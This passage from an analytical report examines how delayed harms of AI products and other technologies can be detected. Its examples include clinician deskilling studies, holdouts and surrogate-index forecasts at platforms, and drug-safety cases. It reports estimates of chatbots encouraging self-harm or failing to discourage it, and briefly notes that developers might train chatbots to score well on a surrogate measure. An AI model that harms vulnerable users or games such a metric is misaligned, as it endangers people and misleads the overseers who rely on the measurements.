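Neither group changed significantly between the first and last stages. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish interval ran from 47% lower to 11% lower. The intervals overlap, so a moderate loss would be compatible with both studies, although they counted different things.

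Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If they are right, withdrawing the tool would repair the harm, unlike in the writing assistant example. But AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The study also had no comparison group and lasted more than three years, during which the inexperienced doctors could have improved enough to hide a loss.

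*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. The study ran longer than any trial of chatbots, but the doctors were also gaining experience, so they might have done even better if they had never used AI.

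A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, and found more large adenomas. The hospital did not randomize its patients, so the groups may have differed, and distraction while the AI is on would not show that doctors had lost skill. The letter also warns that the adenoma detection rate may stop predicting cancer prevention once software raises it by finding tiny growths, which would make it another proxy that became unreliable when optimized.

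*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. With one study showing deskilling and two contrary results, nobody can yet estimate how often AI weakens doctors' unaided detection.

### Customer support during outages

Some workers appear to keep what they learn from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Access to it raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average.

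The assistant sometimes failed without warning, which roughly tested how agents performed without it. *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that during these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who never had.

The assistant had learned from successful conversations, so its suggestions showed novices how the best agents handled a problem. The novices had little skill to lose, and they read good examples while still dealing with customers themselves. The most experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work declined slightly while they had the assistant. The average result during outages doesn't show whether these agents also became worse at working without it. As in the trials that compared hints with answers, how people use the AI probably matters more than whether they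 have it.

An outage is also easy to arrange. A company could switch off its assistant for randomly chosen workers for an hour every month and see whether the gap between assisted and unassisted work grows.

### How faster work hid a possible loss

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and the dosimetrists who design the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which staff explained their thinking as they worked.

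The paper uses "asymptomatic" for changes in behavior that ordinary performance measures miss and that alarm nobody at first. Its main example is "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgment. A senior doctor who used the phrase said he had once sensed immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often.

Meanwhile, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. Like the practice scores of students who used AI, these figures could improve while unaided ability declined. The habits that cause such a decline could even help improve the figures. One dosimetrist who usually drafted three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version, which saves time but also reduces practice. An administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good, and a harm-rate cap based on the same figures would not have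 been exceeded.

The study contains several kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in strength.

| Kind of evidence | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|
| Fear | Doctors worried about becoming rubber stamps for the AI |
| Reported loss | By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand |
| Observed behavior | A dosimetrist considered fewer alternative plans |
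| Unaided performance | In a workshop exercise, a couple of dosimetrists planned a case without AI and took longer than they used to |

Only the last row comes close to measuring a lost skill, and Ehsan and colleagues describe the exercise as informal. They report no timed test from before the AI arrived and no comparison clinic without AI. Fears are a poor substitute for such a test because people can worry about a loss that never happens or miss one that does. As evidence that people can miss a loss, Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which AI users thought they were improving while they became dependent.

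The timeline is also approximate, because it records when staff noticed a change and told a researcher, not when their ability began to decline. They began to voice concern after a few months, and their complaints became more concrete at around six months. The researchers also changed the software during the year, adding a record of who had changed a plan and why, in response to staff concerns about relying on the AI. Three of the seven participating dosimetrists is a large share, but all seven were volunteers at a single hospital system, so the result doesn't establish how common the problem is elsewhere.

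Some staff took precautions. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and a physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the software's output before seeing it. Nobody tested whether these habits preserved skill. If they did, a rule requiring some unaided work might protect experts better than a dose cap that limits AI use without ensuring practice.

### Why incident reports miss gradual harm

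The cancer clinic had no incident to report because no error had occurred and plan quality remained acceptable. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between a harm and its appearance in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, and record and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it within scope.

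Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a sudden, dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six steps and a gradual harm has a 30% chance. About half of the sudden harms would then reach the database, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the gradual ones. The main databases also rely heavily on news stories, and a slow loss of skill rarely gives journalists an event to write about.

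Researchers have not filled this gap. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on cognitive and mental health risks, none about deskilling. They argue that such harms are less tangible than harms such as toxic text, and harder to identify early.

Changes in reporting can also affect incident counts more than changes in harm do. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and their estimated count rose from two in 2024 to more than 10,000 in 2025. Two broad reports accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was about figures OpenAI had published on its own users.

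### When total harm rises and harm per use falls

To get around this, Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm and exposure separately. They started with OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and its data on how often successive models responded badly. They scaled both up to all chatbot users in the United States.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
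|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share of conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

In these estimates, "harm" means a bad response, not an injury. The estimates also assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for companion apps designed to agree with users. Mengesha and colleagues are only 59% confident that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling.

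If the estimates are roughly right, which chatbots would have been allowed depends on the type of cap. A limit of 3 million bad conversations a year would have allowed the chatbots of 2024 and stopped the safer ones of 2025. A 50% limit on the rate of bad conversations would have stopped the 2024 chatbots and allowed the 2025 ones, even though 1.6 million more conversations went wrong in 2025. A cap on the total in effect limits exposure, because a growing product must improve as fast as it grows or stop growing. Capping the rate tests the product's quality, but the number of people harmed can still rise without limit.

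Annual totals also lag behind changes in weekly harm. Applying the same assumptions to single weeks gives about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 a week in December 2025, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. Between those dates, weekly harm rose and then fell as OpenAI introduced better models. A cap on the 2025 total would have penalized the product after OpenAI had fixed much of the problem.

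Dividing by exposure introduces an error when harms are delayed. Suppose a product gains 4 million new users in its first year and 12 million in its second, and that 2% of them suffer some harm a year after they start. In the second year, 80,000 cases appear. Divided by that year's 12 million new users, the rate is about 0.7%, so the product looks three times safer than it is. If it gains another 12 million users in the third year, the measured rate rises to 2% although the product hasn't changed. To calculate the correct rate, an analyst would have to divide the cases by the number of people who started a year earlier, which requires knowing how long the harm takes to appear.

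## Long platform experiments and forecasts from early data

Some internet companies have measured slow effects on their users by running randomized experiments for months or years. Most concern advertising, search and social media feeds. But as with AI companies now, the effects these companies cared about arrived later than the decisions they had to make. Some waited for the effects, and others tried to forecast them from early data.

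### How Google measured a learned habit

People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, including useful ones. Google's researchers call this ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version of a product (A) or a new one (B), measures ads blindness badly. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that a change to the ads affects clicks immediately, and that the size of this effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small variations can hide a gradual change in users' habits.

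They found two ways around this. One is to end the experiment with a "post-period" in which both groups see the same version, so any difference that remains must come from what the groups saw earlier. But the company learns nothing about habits until the main experiment is over, which can take several months.

The other method compares long-exposed users with newly exposed ones. Google keeps one group on version B throughout. Every day it also draws a new random group from a large pool of users who normally see version A, and shows them version B for that day only. Both groups see the same version on the same day, so the season and other updates affect them equally. If the groups behave differently, the cause is the first group's longer experience of version B.

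Suppose users click on 100 ads per thousand searches under version A, and on 120 when they first see version B, which shows more ads. Three months later, users who are new to B still click on 120, but those who have seen it since the start click on 95. Long exposure has reduced clicks by 25, so B now gets 5 fewer than A instead of 20 more.

Google's studies usually took about three months each. After each of ten changes to the ads system, users' habits moved towards a new level roughly exponentially and at about the same rate. This shared rate makes it possible to forecast the full change from early data. If half of the change takes six weeks, about a fifth happens in the first two weeks, so an analyst can multiply the two-week result by five to estimate the full change. This also multiplies the margin of error by five.

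Hohnhold and O'Brien report in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on drove these changes in habits. Google used a model to predict the later effect from early measurements of ad quality. The model was based on very few studies because each data point took three months to collect. Hohnhold and colleagues also found the effects of changes to the look of the page much harder to predict.

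The research led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Google reports that this was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported showing more ads.

An AI company could adapt both of Google's designs. In the post-period, it would test both groups without the AI. Because the company had assigned past use at random, a difference in scores would show the effect of that use. But ads blindness starts to build up on the first day. If a harm from AI began in the sixth month, neither design would detect it in a three-month experiment.

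### Effects that grew or faded

Other long experiments also produced different results from short ones. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month test at Pandora, a music streaming service, that varied how many audio ads people heard. More ads led people to listen less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested.

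Early gains can also be misleading. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page that replaced a button for the Outlook website with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The increase in button clicks then shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people were clicking because they were confused, and Microsoft stopped the experiment early. The change would have passed a release gate based only on total clicks.

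A benefit can take much longer to start fading. The messaging service WeChat showed trending topics in its search box to about half of 3.6 million users for 20 weeks, hoping that people would search more often. According to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, the benefit fluctuated for seven weeks without any clear decline and then fell steadily. A four-week test would have ended well before the decline. WeChat decided not to release the feature.

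At Google, Microsoft and WeChat, longer-term results led to a different decision from the one the earliest results might have supported. At Pandora, the effect grew over time but stayed in the same direction.

### Nine years without ads on Facebook

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a company withholds a change for a long time. Facebook has had one for advertising since 2013. When people open an account, the company randomly assigns a small share of them to see almost no ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put that share at 0.5% of all users at the time of their study in 2022, or roughly 14.5 million of 2.9 billion people.

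The researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the holdout. They offered each person a randomly chosen sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month. They carried out a random 2% of the choices, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median was $31.95 in the holdout and $31.04 among those who saw ads. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study would probably have detected a difference of $3.18, or 10%.

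This is good evidence that years of ads do not greatly reduce what Facebook is worth to the people who still use it. The survey covered only active users, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. The measure would also be a poor test for dependence, because someone who can't easily give up a product will demand more money to do so.

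People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, but they valued it about as much. An analyst who used time as a proxy for value would have concluded that the ads made Facebook considerably less valuable to users.

Facebook created the holdout to check that its systems were working properly, and the researchers used it nine years later to answer a different question. Nobody can list every late harm before a release, but a company that keeps a holdout can test both groups for a harm first suspected years later.

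### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Facebook assigned people to its holdout before they had seen any ads. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why that timing matters. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to either the feed X's algorithm selects or a feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final sample was 4,965 people, about three quarters of whom had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

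Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among people who already had the algorithm, switching it off changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, and not in a liberal direction. The margin of error was about 0.04, so the data rule out a reversal anywhere near as large as the original shift.

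Gauthier and colleagues have evidence for one explanation, which is that turning off the algorithm does not undo choices it has already influenced. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and when the researchers switched it off for some users, those users kept following the accounts they had followed before. Among people newly given the algorithm, even the chronological feed came to contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

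However, the researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study, not by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the contrast, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in unrecorded ways, such as how much they want to control what they see. Seven weeks may also be too short for views to drift back. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), outside experts praised the design, but Celia Díaz Catalán noted that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades.

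The algorithm had no detectable effect on two other political attitudes, party loyalty and affective polarization (hostility towards the other party). A stronger intervention can shift affective polarization quickly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed how many hostile or antidemocratic political posts 1,256 people saw on X, and found an effect within ten days. They took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasted.

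If the X researchers are right about persistence, an experiment that removes a feature from long-standing users can find no effect even if the feature changed them. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and detected no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this result is compatible with a lasting effect from earlier exposure. The trial that took ChatGPT away for two weeks could likewise detect only harms that fade when use stops. To detect harms that don't fade, a company has to withhold the product or feature from some people who have never used it.

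### What a holdout can and cannot do

A holdout lets nearly everyone use a product while the company continues to measure its late effects. If the study chatbot from the earlier examples went to all but 0.5% of the million people who want to join each week, the first week's holdout would contain 5,000 people. Lehr's rule requires about 3,900 people in each group to detect the chatbot's harm, so this holdout is large enough to show the harm once it appears in week 26, provided that at least that many of its members take the unassisted writing test.

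A holdout can shorten the detection lag because it gives researchers an unexposed group to compare with the users. The dispute over the Polish colonoscopy results has lasted so long partly because the study had no such group. But a holdout cannot shorten the onset latency, and it prevents few cases. Over the 34 weeks before correction, it would keep 170,000 people off the chatbot, preventing 3,400 of the 680,000 cases.

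Admitting a randomly chosen first million people and making everyone else wait would give much the same information as the holdout. It would harm 20,000 people instead of about 677,000, but it would delay the benefits for those who wait. A holdout is therefore reasonable if the harms are mild or reversible, but an exposure cap is safer if they are severe and lasting.

Effects that spread between people are harder to measure because they also reach the holdout group. In the earlier example of such effects, the comparison would show a harm of 2 percentage points when the true harm was 5. The company could reveal effects that spread within a school by holding out whole schools instead of individual students. It would then need many schools, because students in the same school tend to resemble one another.

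People in an AI company's holdout can also use a competitor's chatbot, a problem Facebook did not face. If half of them did, and it affected them in the same way, the measured difference would shrink from 2 points to 1, and each group would need about 16,000 people. Withholding one feature, such as a chatbot's memory or an unusually warm personality, would be easier than keeping people off chatbots altogether.

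Many platforms also keep a holdout group of users who receive none of the experimental changes, which lets them measure the changes' combined effect. This would reveal drift that accumulates over ten small updates, but not which update caused it, so the company would still need separate experiments before it could repair the product.

### Forecasting with a surrogate index

Companies that don't want to wait can try to predict the late effect. Doctors have long used surrogates for this purpose, such as tumor size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into a single forecast.

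The method needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received the treatment and how their surrogates changed, but has not run long enough to record the late outcome. The second is a set of older records on other people, which includes the same surrogates and the late outcome but need not include the treatment. An analyst then takes three steps:

1. In the older records, estimate how the surrogates predict the late outcome.
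2. Apply that formula to everyone in the experiment, which gives each person a predicted late outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

In the simplest case, the forecast is

γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …,

where Δ₁ is the treatment's effect on the first surrogate and γ₁ is the weight that this surrogate received in step 1.

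The forecast is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the treatment and control groups differ only in the treatment, which random assignment ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that once an analyst knows a person's surrogates, knowing whether that person received the treatment doesn't improve the prediction. Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogates, or if some unrecorded trait influences both the surrogates and the outcome. The third, called comparability, is that the surrogates predict the outcome the same way in both data sets.

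Athey and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate a failure of surrogacy. In records of informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait ad gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so a forecast based on clicks would overestimate sales. Including the time people spend on the seller's website in the forecast would probably reduce the error.

The same kind of failure can reverse the sign of a forecast. Suppose a company wants to know how its study chatbot will affect students' scores on an unassisted writing exam at the end of the year. In older school records, students scored 2 points higher on the exam for each additional essay they completed per month. The chatbot helps students complete 3 more essays a month, so the forecast is a gain of 6 points. But students now let the chatbot do most of the drafting, and the lost practice lowers their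 scores by 10 points, so the true effect is a loss of 4 points.

An early unassisted test might correct the forecast. In this invented example, the formula includes both surrogates, with an essay worth 1 point and each point on the early test worth 0.7. The result depends on when the students take the test.

| Surrogates in the forecast | Calculation | Forecast | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays completed | 2 × 3 | +6 | −4 |
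| Essays and an unassisted test, after scores have fallen by 10 points | 1 × 3 − 0.7 × 10 | −4 | −4 |
| Essays and an unassisted test, before scores have fallen | 1 × 3 − 0.7 × 0 | +3 | −4 |

The last row matters most for late harms, because a surrogate that has not yet changed adds nothing to the forecast, however well it predicts the outcome in older records.

### How well the forecasts have worked

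The best-known successful forecast concerns a job training program for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 5,445 people in Riverside to the program or a control group and used records to track them for nine years. The program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. Athey and colleagues tested whether early data would have predicted this increase. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment, then applied the resulting formula to Riverside.

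| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Forecast from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The forecast from six quarters of data was nearly right. Assuming that the early effect would continue would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80%, because much of that effect faded. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so part of the outcome was already known. Without those quarters, the actual effect was about 5.3 points and the forecast was about 5.0, so the overlap does not explain the forecast's accuracy.

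But the analysts knew that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year result. Someone who stopped after two quarters would have forecast 3.3 points, about half the true effect, with no way of knowing it was too low. Comparability also failed a direct statistical test, although the discrepancy was only about 1 percentage point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The forecast therefore depended heavily on that assumption, because the data alone could not show whether the program helped or hurt.

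Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe a much larger test over a shorter time in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023). They examined 200 experiments on Netflix's personalization algorithms, which together compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one. They used data from the first 14 days to forecast each version's average effect over 63 days. The forecast and the full result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

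That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The first 14 days also made up more than a fifth of the outcome. The forecast identified 65% of the versions that proved significantly better after 63 days. Of the versions it recommended, 79% proved significantly better and none proved significantly worse.

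Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that Netflix gains more from running many short tests than fewer long ones. If a short test misses an improvement, the company loses only that improvement, but missing a harm is more serious. If the method detected harmful versions at the same 65% rate, about a third of them would look neutral after two weeks.

Forecasts over longer periods have been less accurate. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method on nine randomized trials in developing countries, which followed people for 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming. On average, the forecasts were little more than half the true effect. They fell further short when the true effect was larger. A true effect of 0.30 standard deviations would typically produce a forecast of about 0.09.

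The researchers made the task easier by learning the formula from each trial's own control group, which largely ensured comparability. They think the main problem was that the surrogates missed some of the ways the treatments worked. They also found no sign that formulas with better predictions in the older records gave less biased forecasts. An AI company therefore could not validate a surrogate just by showing that it predicts the late outcome well among people who have never used the product.

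Bernard and colleagues suggest treating such a forecast as a reasonable lower limit on a long-term benefit. For a harm, the same tendency to underestimate makes the product look safer than it is.

### When the treatment continues

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that the standard surrogate index covers only the lasting effect of what happened during the experiment. Unlike job training, chatbot use continues afterward, and the index leaves out any further effect of that use.

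The proposed solution is to forecast one week at a time. Analysts use the experiment to learn how one week's behavior predicts the next, with separate formulas for people with and without the new feature. They apply both formulas to the latest data to forecast the following week, then use those forecasts to predict the week after, and so on. This assumes that behavior will continue to develop as it did during the experiment.

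The researchers tested the method on two WeChat experiments. One ran for seven weeks with 1.3 million people and tested search-box shortcuts to recently used apps. With only two weeks of data, the forecast for the seventh week was about 5% too high. In the other, the 20-week test of trending topics, the method predicted the decline fairly well from data up to week 8, 9 or 10, but by then the benefit had begun to fall or was about to. These forecasts show that the method can extend a trend, but they are weaker evidence that it could have predicted the decline as early as week 4, when the benefit still looked stable.

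Across both experiments, the method reduced average bias by about 60% compared with simpler approaches, but its weekly forecasts were erratic. In five of the six comparisons that the researchers highlight, assuming that the effect would stay constant gave a smaller mean squared error, which counts random errors as well as bias. A company might prefer the new method for learning the general direction of an effect, but the method's estimates for particular weeks deserve little confidence.

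### Harms whose late outcomes nobody has recorded

All of these tests relied on records of the late outcome. Athey and colleagues had nine years of employment data, and Netflix had many experiments that had already run for 63 days. Nobody has comparable records linking people's first weeks with an AI chatbot to their skills, beliefs or relationships years later, so analysts cannot complete the first step of the method for most of the harms in question.

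Skills are the most promising exception. Schools have decades of records that link early test scores to later ones, and an early unassisted test measures nearly the same thing as a later exam. But those records come from students who learned without chatbots. A student who scores low because the material is hard may catch up through practice, while one who gets the same score after using a chatbot instead of practicing may not. Forecasts based on the old records would then understate the harm.

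The easiest early measurements of attachment and preference drift may point in the wrong direction. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots shrank while attachment to them grew, so a forecast based on appeal would have wrongly predicted a decline in attachment. Direct questions about missing the chatbot would be better surrogates, but no study has shown what the answers predict about a person's life a year later.

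The forecasts that worked best also used early values of the outcome itself, such as early employment to predict later employment. This can work for harms that build up gradually from the first day, but not for harms that start late, because the early value is zero until onset. For late harms, an analyst would need some other early change that reliably comes before the harm, and would have to observe the harm in other people first to identify it.

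AI companies could collect the missing records. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogate indices that long studies have already validated. A company could randomly assign people to several versions of its chatbot, such as some that give answers and some that give hints, and follow them and a holdout group for a year. If early tests taken without the chatbot correctly predicted which versions did lasting damage, the company would have some basis for using those tests to approve later versions. Testing ten versions side by side would take one year instead of the ten needed to test them in turn.

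Even a validated surrogate could stop working. A new model might change behavior in ways the tested versions did not, as Google found when it tried to predict the effects of a new page design. Developers might also train their chatbots to do well on the surrogate, which would turn it into another proxy. The company would need to keep following a holdout for at least some later releases to check whether its early forecasts still hold.

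Until such records exist, early measurements can give better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. If students do much worse on an unassisted test after two weeks, the company has good reason to investigate before admitting more people. If their scores haven't changed, there may be no harm, or it may not have started yet.

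## How drug testing and radiation protection handle late harm

Regulators of medicines and radiation have dealt with delayed harm for decades, and both use caps. Drug regulators in effect cap exposure by limiting a new drug to trial patients until it is approved. Radiation regulators cap the dose that workers may receive. If caps were useless against harm that nobody can yet observe, there should be evidence of it in these two fields.

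### What a drug company must show before approval

In the 1990s, Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on how many patients a company should study before it sells a medicine for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out the resulting guideline, known as ICH E1. About 1,500 people should take the drug, including those who take it only briefly. Between 300 and 600 of them should take it for six months, and 100 for a year.

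These numbers are based on experience that most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, within the first few months. The one-year group is meant to catch exceptions. If none of its 100 members has a serious side effect, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of seeing at least one case of other harms, assuming 600 patients in the six-month group.

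| Share of patients harmed | Harm appears within six months | Harm appears in months 7 to 12 | Harm appears later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0 |
| 1% | 99.8% | 63% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 45% | 10% | 0 |

Seeing a case doesn't establish that the drug caused it. The guideline notes that longer studies often lack a comparison group, which makes the cause harder to judge. With the study chatbot from the earlier examples, about 12 of 100 users would fail the writing test instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

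The guideline states that trials are not expected to describe side effects rarer than 1 in 1,000, and that the choice of 100 patients is largely a matter of judgment. It calls for larger or longer studies if animal tests or related drugs suggest late harm, and states that they may be needed if the evidence of benefit rests on a surrogate endpoint. The United States and Japan require the one-year data before approval, but the guideline allows companies in Europe to submit them afterward.

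### Rofecoxib and the disputed 18 months

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

An early warning came from a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with arthritis. Those on rofecoxib had 2.4 times the risk of a heart attack. But nobody in the trial took a placebo. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, the researchers suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. ICH E1 warns that comparing a drug with another active drug does not show how often a problem would occur in people taking neither.

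Firmer evidence came from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent growths in the bowel. In 2005, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. They wrote that the additional risk became apparent only after 18 months.

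A correction the journal published in June 2006 cast doubt on whether rofecoxib is a clear case of harm that starts late. Physician's First Watch (2006) reports that the original paper had misstated which statistical test it used, and that the journal's consultant said the data didn't show that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by its claim that the risk rose only after 18 months of use. The cardiologist Steven Nissen told CBS News that the supposed delay had been a key defense in lawsuits over the drug.

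The final analysis of the trial, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (Baron, Sandler and colleagues, 2008), found that patients on the drug had 1.79 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or related death, and that this ratio changed little over time. The data were compatible with a risk that rose early, so most of the five-year delay before withdrawal was probably the time it took to detect the harm.

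A rough calculation supports this reading. APPROVe's two groups had 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients per year. By Lehr's rule, a one-year trial would need about 3,500 people per group to detect that difference, and a three-year trial about 1,100. APPROVe had about 1,300 per group, so it would have needed most of its three years to detect the difference even if the risk began on the first day. The 100 patients recommended in ICH E1 would have had one or two events in a year, too few to raise concern.

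There may still be a short delay before the harm begins. In the British medical records that Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied, risk was clearly higher only among people who had taken the drug continuously for more than three months. But the margins of error for shorter and longer use overlap.

### Watching a drug after approval

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely mainly on reports from doctors and patients who suspect a side effect. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that more than 90% of serious side effects go unreported. Reporting also works poorly when a harm is delayed or already common. For example, a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

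Health records offer another source. Moslemzadeh and colleagues went back to the British records to see how early an analyst could have found the problem. They used two methods:

- A case-control comparison matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not, and checked which group was more likely to be taking the drug at the time. The link became statistically significant after three years of sales.
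- A case-crossover comparison looked only at people who had had such an event. It compared their use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier three-month periods. Because each person serves as their own comparison, fixed traits such as sex cancel out. This method found a link after two years, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found a strong signal even earlier, in European records from the third quarter of 2000.

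These results are encouraging, but the analysts already knew which drug and which harm to examine. A regulator in 2001 would have been screening many drugs for many possible harms and sorting through false alarms. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that growing sales inflate the case-crossover estimate, because people are then more likely to be taking the drug in a later period than in an earlier one. Sales grew in the first two years, which may be why the estimated risk was almost four times normal after two years but only 1.8 times normal over the whole period.

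### Diethylstilbestrol and a delay of decades

Some drug harms start late. American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of estrogen, to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that the drug reached 5 to 10 million American mothers and children. Women whose mothers took DES while pregnant with them have about 40 times the usual risk of a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix, and about 1 in 1,000 of them developed it.

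UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018) describes how doctors in Boston linked DES to cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. In 1966 they began seeing young women with a cancer previously known only in much older women. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES and wondered if it mattered. The doctors collected eight cases in patients aged 15 to 22 and found that seven of the eight mothers had taken the drug, compared with one of 32 mothers in a control group. They published the result in April 1971, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) soon warned against giving DES to pregnant women.

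No feasible trial before approval would have caught this. A study that followed the mothers for a year would have ended when their daughters were a few months old. Eight cases exposed the harm only because this cancer is very rare in young women. DES also raised the daughters' risk of infertility from 15% to 33%, which affected far more people. But a doctor who saw a few infertile patients would have had no reason to ask what their mothers took decades earlier.

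A randomized trial published in 1953 found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, yet some doctors went on prescribing it for 18 years. If regulators had required proof of benefit for continued use, they could have prevented many of the cancer cases among the daughters of women who took it, even without knowing about the risk.

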